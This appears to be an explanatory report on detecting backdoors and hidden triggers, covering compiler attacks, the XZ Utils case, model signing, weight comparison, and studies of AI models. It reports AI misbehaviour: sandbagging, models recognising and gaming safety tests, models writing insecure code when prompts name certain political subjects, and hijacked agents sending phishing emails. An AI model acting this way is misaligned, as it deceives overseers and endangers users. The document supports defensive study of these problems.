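Thompson described a compiler with two hidden functions. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password known to the attacker. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it added both functions to the new compiler. The attacker could then delete every trace from the source, so a reader would find nothing wrong in either program, and recompiling either one would reproduce the problem. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

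Thompson had read about the idea in an Air Force review of Multics, an earlier operating system, and he tried it on real users. According to David A. Wheeler, a security researcher who has collected the history, a mistake made Thompson's compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. The users noticed the growth, but Thompson was not sure they ever understood the cause. Criminals later used a simpler version of the idea. In 2015, a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools added malicious code to an estimated 4,000 or more iPhone apps whose developers had written nothing malicious.

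### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, his 2009 dissertation, gives a way to find out whether a compiler matches its source. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, s is its source code and T is an unrelated compiler. Write c(s, X) for the file that results when compiler X compiles s. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the test has three steps:

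1. Compile the source with the unrelated compiler, which gives B = c(s, T).
2. Compile the same source again with the result, which gives C = c(s, B).
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will usually look very different from A, because T translates programs differently. But if A matches s, then A and B are two translations of the same source and should behave identically, so they should turn s into the same file. C should then equal c(s, A), which is A itself. If A contains hidden behavior that is missing from s, C and A will differ, unless T adds the same behavior.

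T can be slow or faulty, and can even contain malicious code, as long as neither the faults nor the malicious code affect this one job. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the defender can choose T after the attack or write a new one. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had corrupted on purpose.

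The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two compilers are independent. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building other software, rebuilt it on three Linux systems with three versions of GCC and got identical files. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds limited confidence, since the three systems share many components. Identical files also show only that the program corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source.

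### The XZ Utils backdoor

The clearest real case of a function that appears only under certain build conditions is the backdoor in XZ Utils, which became public on 29 March 2024. XZ Utils is a free data-compression package found on most Linux systems. Releases 5.6.0 in February and 5.6.1 in March contained the backdoor, which affected SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. SSH does not use XZ directly, but some Linux distributions had modified SSH in a way that loaded XZ's library. Anyone with a certain secret key could run commands on an affected server without logging in.

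Freund, who discovered the backdoor, lists the conditions in his original report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). The build added the backdoor only when it targeted Linux on common 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, used the standard GNU tools, and was making a package in the format used by Debian or the one used by Fedora and Red Hat. Someone who downloaded the release and compiled it by hand would have got a clean library. Freund suspected that the packaging condition was meant to hinder investigators.

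A system could therefore have a bad release installed without having a working backdoor. Red Hat (2024) reported evidence of successful injection in builds for Debian's unstable version. Fedora 40's test version included release 5.6.0, but Red Hat believed the injection had not taken effect there. The NixOS distribution also shipped a bad release with the backdoor inactive. An administrator could use a list of version numbers to decide what to replace, but could not determine from it whether a server had been open to attack.

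Even on an affected server, testers would have struggled to trigger the backdoor because they lacked the secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues' argument based on digital signatures relies on the same kind of protection.

Reading the public source code did not reveal the backdoor either. XZ's developers kept their code in a public repository but published releases as separate archives. The attacker hid most of the malicious material in the repository as compressed test files, which look normal in a compression project and can't be read by eye. The instructions that built it into the library were only in the archives, so only the archives produced a vulnerable version, as a message on Debian's mailing list (2024) pointed out.

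Many distributions built from such archives. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates automatically from the repository. The researchers could not establish the archive's origin for nine, and the rest used archives that developers had prepared separately. Developers often add harmless files to these, such as ready-made build instructions, so a difference from the repository was no reason for suspicion.

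Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that SSH logins on his Debian machines were slow and used a lot of processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen unexplained errors from a memory-checking tool, and he traced both problems to the XZ library. At first he thought someone had compromised only Debian's package.

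The backdoor had by then reached mainly test versions of Linux, and nobody seems to have used it. Corbet (2024), in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, calls the discovery a massive piece of luck but also credits a community that lets curious people investigate odd behaviour. The case only partly supports the view that origins must be verified. The flaw was in how the releases were made, as the view would predict, but the existing checks on origin had all passed, and the backdoor was caught by someone watching the running program.

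### Checks that might have stopped it

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it under the same conditions gets an identical file. This exposes a tampered build machine, because an untampered machine will produce a different file. Reproducibility alone would not have exposed the XZ backdoor because, as Lins and colleagues point out, repeating a build from a compromised archive reproduces the compromise.

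*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes building the software twice, once from the archive and once from the repository, and comparing the results. Harmless extra files in the archive should not change the finished library. When Malka tried this with the backdoored release on NixOS, the two libraries were identical, because NixOS did not meet the backdoor's packaging condition. Once he made the build appear to meet it, the libraries differed: the one from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210. The comparison therefore has to use the build conditions of the version that people will run, just as testers of a quantized model have to test the quantized form.

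The method works only on software that builds reproducibly. Malka checked the core NixOS packages at 17 dates between 2017 and 2023. XZ was reproducible every time, but on 12 of the dates one or two other packages were not.

*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) instead suggests preventing backdoors by isolating the phases of a build from one another. If the phase that builds the library cannot reach the test files, it cannot take malicious code from them. This would have kept the backdoor out of XZ even if nobody had suspected anything.

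AI models can also compare finished programs. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 summarised the differences between the compiled library in 5.6.0 and an older version, and correctly judged the changes malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged the changes benign from its own summaries but malicious from GPT-5's. This is one famous case, and GPT-5 may have learned about it in training, so the result is weak evidence of how often the method would catch an unknown backdoor.

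### Signed records for models

A model's weights resemble a compiled program. Training produces them from data, code and random numbers, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. Many parties also handle them. One company trains a model, another adapts it, a volunteer quantizes it, and a public site distributes the result.

Signatures can protect the weights in transit. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes the procedure. The producer computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the list of hashes. The recipient checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. If they match, nobody has changed the files since the producer signed them.

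A signature on the files alone does not show what went into them. The producer can also sign statements about the model, such as which data and process produced it or what it scored on a test. Google (2023) makes the same distinction when it promotes SLSA, a standard for signed descriptions of how software was built.

Any later change, including fine-tuning or quantization, invalidates the old signature for the new files. The coalition wants whoever makes the change to sign the result and pass on the earlier records, so that a hospital using a quantized medical model could trace it back through each company to the original. It also recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between. Recipients should check the files just before loading them. The record should also include the loading settings, since Liu and Yan's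 signed file would have been harmless at 16 bits and harmful at 4.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software for signing models of any size and format, and NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. The fuller records of data and process are less developed than signing, and support for them in this software was still only planned when the coalition published its guidance.

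### Comparing a model with its declared base

If a seller says that a model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the recipient can also check the change by subtracting the public model's weights from the seller's, as Khilar did. Zeng and colleagues recommend this check to sites that host models, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while an edit like Lazarus changes a few weights by a lot.

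The difference comes from how training works. At each step, training adjusts a weight w by

Δw = −η × ∂L/∂w

where L measures the model's error on the current examples, ∂L/∂w is how much the error would change if w changed slightly, and η is a small number that keeps the steps short. Most weights have some influence on most answers, so most of them move a little. A Lazarus edit leaves almost all of them alone and has to change the rest a great deal.

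A single figure for the total change may not show whether fine-tuning changed many neurons slightly or a few neurons a lot. In a layer of 12,000 neurons of equal size, moving each neuron by 1% of its size gives a total distance of 0.01 × √12,000, or about 1.1 times the size of one neuron. Moving just seven neurons by 41% each gives about the same total, since 0.41 × √7 is also about 1.1. An examiner who looked at each neuron separately would see the difference.

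Zeng and colleagues recommend this but did not measure how well it works, since their own detection tests used no reference model. A concentrated change also does not prove an attack, because an honest developer may train only selected parts of a model or correct a single fact by editing a few weights. The comparison would probably miss a backdoor that training had spread over many weights.

### Why training is hard to repeat

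The strictest check would be to retrain the model and compare the weights, as Malka rebuilt and compared compiled libraries. The check is fairly easy for compiled software. Wheeler notes that compilers generally give the same output for the same input, apart from details such as embedded dates, and recompiling a small package takes minutes.

Training a large model uses thousands of chips that add up numbers in parallel. The order of the additions can vary from run to run, which alters the rounding as a compiler's reordering does. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so tiny differences can grow over many thousands of steps. Engineers can fix the order of the additions, the order of the data and the random starting weights, but this takes careful record-keeping and can slow training. An outsider repeating the run would also need the training data, which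 developers of leading models rarely publish, and as much computing power as the original run.

The comparison is much less useful if training cannot be repeated exactly. Two untampered runs can differ in almost every weight, so an edit to seven neurons would go unnoticed among billions of ordinary differences. Wheeler's method requires untampered results to be identical, so it does not carry over directly to training. Even if training could be repeated exactly, the comparison would miss a backdoor that came from poisoned training data, because the second model would have it too. Lins and colleagues describe the same problem for archives.

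Later steps are much easier to repeat. Simple quantization applies a fixed rounding rule, so someone who has the original weights, the software version and the settings should be able to reproduce the quantized file and compare hashes. A match would at least show that a volunteer who published a quantized copy added nothing to it.

### A valid signature on a bad release

The XZ archives had valid signatures, so a user who checked them would have correctly learned that the archives came from an authorised developer. Tukaani, the project's site, confirms that a developer known as Jia Tan created and signed both malicious releases. Tan, probably a pseudonym, began contributing useful work in 2021, while other accounts pressed the unpaid maintainer to accept more help. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) dates the attacker's first release to December 2022, over a year before the first malicious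 one.

Signing a model has the same limit, as both Zeng and colleagues and the coalition acknowledge. A signature shows who vouched for the files and whether they have changed, but not whether the model is safe. The coalition responds that users can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have made a false claim. That deters a company with a reputation to lose, but it does little to deter an attacker with a disposable identity, and users can act only after somebody discovers the deception.

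Public logs of every release help against a different threat, a stolen signing key. The key's owner can check the log for releases they did not make. If the owner is the attacker, the log contains nothing unusual. Requiring a second person to approve each change makes an insider's work harder, and Lins and colleagues suggest such reviews for source code. Reviewing weights is less useful because a colleague can't read them, though a record of who had write access would still narrow an investigation.

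Comparison with a base model fails if the base is itself tampered with. Let w be the clean weights, p the planted change and f the later fine-tuning. The recipient then computes

(w + p + f) − (w + p) = f

and the planted change cancels out. A company that trains its own model from scratch has no outside reference at all, and neither does a customer who can use a model only through an online service.

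Records of origin also can't rule out a function that nobody planted. Dubiński and colleagues' fish recipes could have entered a training set by accident, and every signature would still have been genuine. Once someone noticed the bad advice, investigators could use the records to trace it to the data and find other models trained on the same material.

Since an altered model may pass all of these checks, Zeng and colleagues also advise limiting what an agent can do. They recommend keeping passwords and important systems out of its reach unless it needs them, logging its commands and network traffic, and requiring a person's approval before it does anything consequential.

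## Where the views part and what would settle it

Limiting what an agent can do helps whichever view is right. How much an organisation should also spend on tests, scans and records depends on questions researchers still dispute, starting with whether the models in their experiments resemble real ones.

### Do planted functions resemble real ones?

Nearly every detection rate in this field comes from models that researchers altered themselves. The rates are useful to a buyer only if they also hold for functions that an adversary hides or that training produces by accident.

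Taylor and colleagues, who ran the sandbagging contest, give reasons why accidental sandbagging could be easier or harder to detect than the planted kind. Their red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason in writing about when or why to do so. A model that came to sandbag through its own reasoning might leave that reasoning where an overseer could read it, which would make it easier to detect. The contest's practice round also suggests that accidental cases may be easier. The red team made only a token effort to hide its models in that round, and prompting the models and reading transcripts mostly worked within 40 person-hours, though the examiners missed one of the two sandbagging models. The same methods failed in the main game, where the red team had worked hard to defeat them, and nobody makes that effort when the sandbagging is accidental.

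Some behaviour that probably arose by accident shows up in written reasoning. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a safety test to doing so nearly as often as US models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was likely fictional. A tester who read only the final answer could have missed this.

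Planted functions may also be easier to deal with. Taylor and colleagues expect password locks to be easier to undo than sandbagging that serves a model's own goals, because such a model might adapt to resist elicitation. Anthropic suspected that planting a backdoor had strengthened the signal its probe picked up. Real adversaries may also choose triggers that are harder to recover than the ones researchers use. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) mentions this limit in its account of Microsoft's scanner. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a test of that size is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 21%.

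The argument from written reasoning and the argument from shallow locks could both be right, because the first is about noticing a function and the second is about undoing it.

### Political words and insecure code

The best-documented candidate for an accidental dormant function in a widely used model is in DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The security company CrowdStrike reported it in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike ran its own copy of the downloadable model, so filters on DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

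The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security. The system prompt described the model as a code generator and usually included who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company in Taiwan, though this had no bearing on the task. Each model attempted every task five times under each of 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 answers per model. Another language model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. Checked against a person's ratings of 85 answers, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

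DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added words, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

That comparison is weak evidence by itself. The model answered each version of the prompt 250 times, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 47 or 48 without the added words. If the answers were independent, the gap is about 2.2 times its standard error. Chance would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in 35, and the researchers had 120 altered prompts to choose from. The pattern across prompts is more persuasive. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, and chance differences would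 be unlikely to cluster on such closely related subjects.

Refusals gave a much clearer result. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the task in detail in its reasoning, then refused in one line. Since there was no outside filter, the refusals had to come from the weights.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. Worse code could then be a side effect, much as poisonous fish recipes led to bad advice about fishing trips. CrowdStrike also stresses that the words make flaws more common on average but do not produce them every time.

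A smaller version of R1 often showed stronger effects. DeepSeek made it by training a Llama model, from the American company Meta, on R1's answers. A buyer who checked only where the original weights came from would have traced the smaller model to Meta and might have seen no reason to test it for Chinese political sensitivities.

Later tests of other models found similar effects, though not in all of them. Booz Allen (2026), a US defence contractor, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that three of the Chinese models wrote code with more flaws when the user worked for the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder changed the most, with about 130% more vulnerabilities. Claude's code became more secure under the same conditions. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi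 K2.5, had the fewest vulnerabilities of all five models, so a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing it. Booz Allen says its evidence does not show that the models contain backdoors.

In October 2026 the company Hirundo tried to remove the effect. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports that apps Qwen3-Coder wrote for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps it wrote for a Chinese one. An instruction to write secure code did not help, but the gap disappeared after Hirundo trained away the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. This fits a side effect of the political training, but it doesn't rule out a planted function that relied on the same associations. Hirundo also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells such repairs.

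A Japanese article by 三村 (2026), *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, reports that cyberattacks succeeded on 70% of the apps generated for the US contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one. Both rates are high enough that a company using Qwen3-Coder without checking its code would have had a serious problem whoever the customer was.

Effects like these look quite different from laboratory backdoors, which typically activate in nearly all triggered cases and almost no others. This model writes vulnerable code fairly often even without the trigger words, and somewhat more often with them. Microsoft's scanner might miss the effect because it looks for a trigger that makes one response nearly certain. A tester who can only prompt the model could find it, but would need to ask about the right subject and collect many answers. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing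 a 19% rate of vulnerable code from a 27.2% rate at the usual significance level, the tester would need about 410 answers with the words and 410 without.

Researchers could test directly whether planted models are good stand-ins, because the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder are public. They could fix the settings of their probes, scanners and AI auditors on planted models, then run them on these two without telling the examiners which words matter. If the methods found the political effects about as often as they find planted ones, their published detection rates would deserve more trust. If they missed the political effects, those rates would apply only to sharp, deliberate triggers.

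The equivalent for real adversaries is a contest in which attackers can read about a detector and practise against it before examiners use it. The sandbagging contest came close to this, but Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from it because it had only ten models and one team of examiners across all its rounds.

### The public record of real cases

The XZ backdoor proves that people plant dormant functions in ordinary software. There is much less evidence that they do so in model weights. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) summarises an August article in which Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World found no publicly documented security backdoor in any major Chinese model, although US officials cite backdoors as a reason to restrict such models. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec,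 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, its method of planting a backdoor in a few neurons.

Neither statement covers the huge number of modified models that individuals upload to public repositories. To confirm a case among these models, investigators would need a trigger that works reliably on the published weights and evidence that someone planted it. Malicious code packed into a model file would not count, because it is ordinary malware.

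Attackers have a motive to tamper with a popular model's weights because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, training is so expensive that many companies reuse the same models, and one compromised model could affect all of them. But attackers may have less need to do so if they can hijack an agent with a few lines of text. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading US models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

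CAISI's evaluation covered three DeepSeek models and four US ones. It measured their performance, cost, resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), and repetition of misleading Chinese government narratives. The announcement of the results doesn't mention a search for backdoors. Later official work also focused on other questions. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured a new Chinese model's hacking ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared another model's general and hacking abilities with those of US models and gave a mixed verdict on its safeguards and security.

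One official evaluation did find behaviour that depends on a condition, in this case language. CAISI reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking is heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An evaluator who tested it only in English could have concluded that the developer had not censored it.

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committees received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex, so governments may know more than is public.

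How much comfort should anyone take from the lack of known cases? Suppose k backdoored models are in use, and each has an independent chance c of becoming public. The chance that nobody has heard of any of them is

P(no known case) = (1 − c)ᵏ

If the chance of detecting each backdoored model (c) is 50%, five such models would leave the record empty only about 3% of the time, so an empty record would be good evidence that there are fewer than five. If c is 5%, an empty record is much weaker evidence, because ten such models would leave it empty 60% of the time, and there would have to be 59 for that chance to fall below 5%.

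Nobody knows c, and it surely varies between models. Many researchers and officials would be eager to publish a backdoor in a leading Chinese model, so the lack of such reports is some evidence that those models don't have one. A little-known version of a model, adapted by one volunteer and downloaded by a few hundred companies, attracts no such attention. Even the XZ backdoor, in software that most Linux systems include, was found largely by luck.

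A survey could replace this guesswork. Researchers would draw a random sample of public checkpoints, secretly mix in some they had altered, and ask examiners to inspect them all. The share of altered models the examiners found would give the detection rate. The researchers would then investigate each flagged model they hadn't altered until they found a working trigger or an innocent explanation. With a sample of 1,000 public checkpoints, a detection rate of 80% and no confirmed backdoor, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.4% of public checkpoints had one, since 3/(1,000 × 0.8) = 0.00375. Chen and colleagues surveyed 100 public models for accidental triggers, so their results can't provide this figure.

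The survey's answer would hold only for backdoors like the ones the researchers had mixed in, so how to interpret it depends on the earlier dispute about planted models. A single confirmed case would be easier to interpret. It would settle whether such attacks happen and give researchers a real example on which to test their detectors.

### What each party can check

People who have studied the same kinds of backdoor disagree about how much an examiner needs to see. CrowdStrike found its effect by sending prompts and rating the answers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, published a proposal for official testing standards that describes the presence of backdoors as measurable. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher whom Pogorelec quotes, says that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires comparing the model with the original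 weights.

Each party has access to different evidence:

| Check | Customer of an online service | Outside evaluator with the weights | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try many inputs | Yes, but through the provider's filters | Yes, with or without filters | Yes |
| Inspect or retrain the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compare with the original weights | No | Only if the original is available | Yes, with a trusted saved copy |
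| Trace the training data and changes | No | Only if the developer shares its records | For its own work, but not for a base model it took from someone else |
| Test the finished agent with its tools and permissions | Yes | Only if the customer cooperates | Only for agents it runs itself |

No party has all the evidence. The developer has the most evidence about the weights but may never learn what customers connect the model to. It also can't assume that its own copy is free of tampering. Microsoft warns that an attacker could alter the weights through a compromised account, storage system or development pipeline, so the risk extends to models that a company builds for its own use. Microsoft recommends repeating the comparison with the base model after every update.

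That comparison requires knowing which model is the base. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. A buyer may then not know which original to ask for.

How much access an examiner needs depends on what switches the function on. A customer could discover that Kimi K2 Thinking censors its answers in Chinese by asking the same questions in two languages. Access to the weights would add little, although CrowdStrike needed the downloadable model to show that R1's refusals came from the weights and not from a filter. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, an examiner without the weights has almost no chance of finding it, while one with both the weights and the original model can look directly at what changed. Even full access to the weights is not enough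 for the specially built models in the cryptographers' theorems.

US officials can recommend tests more easily than they can require them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI's tasks include assessing potential security vulnerabilities in foreign AI systems. Neither duty applies to developers or buyers. Just Security's proposal would add standards on backdoors, jailbreaks and hijacking for models from any country. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, can already write such guidelines but cannot make them binding.

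A standard for backdoors would also be harder to apply than one for jailbreaks. A tester can try a known jailbreak and count how often it works. A result of "no backdoor found" means little unless the standard states which kinds of backdoor the test can find, how often it finds them and what access the tester had. Testing a system in the form people use is easier. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant thoroughly in the environment where it will be used and not to rely on generic benchmarks. A regulator could require that now, or a buyer could write it into a contract.

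Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Rest of World that a ban is unnecessary because developers can train censorship out of a Chinese model after its release and label products that contain the model. That could work for censorship, because anyone can ask the forbidden questions afterwards and see whether the model answers. It offers less protection against a secret trigger, because testers who don't know the trigger can't check in the same way whether it still works.

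Researchers could measure the value of each kind of access by giving several teams the same mixture of altered and clean models and the same number of hours. One team would have only an online interface, another the weights, a third the weights and the original models, and a fourth all of these plus permission to retrain the models. In the Lazarus study, AI auditors without the originals failed to identify many of the altered checkpoints. If a team with the originals found nearly all the altered models, regulators would have a strong reason to require developers to keep the originals and make them available to examiners. If it did little better than teams without them, the money might be better spent on testing finished agents and recording what they do.
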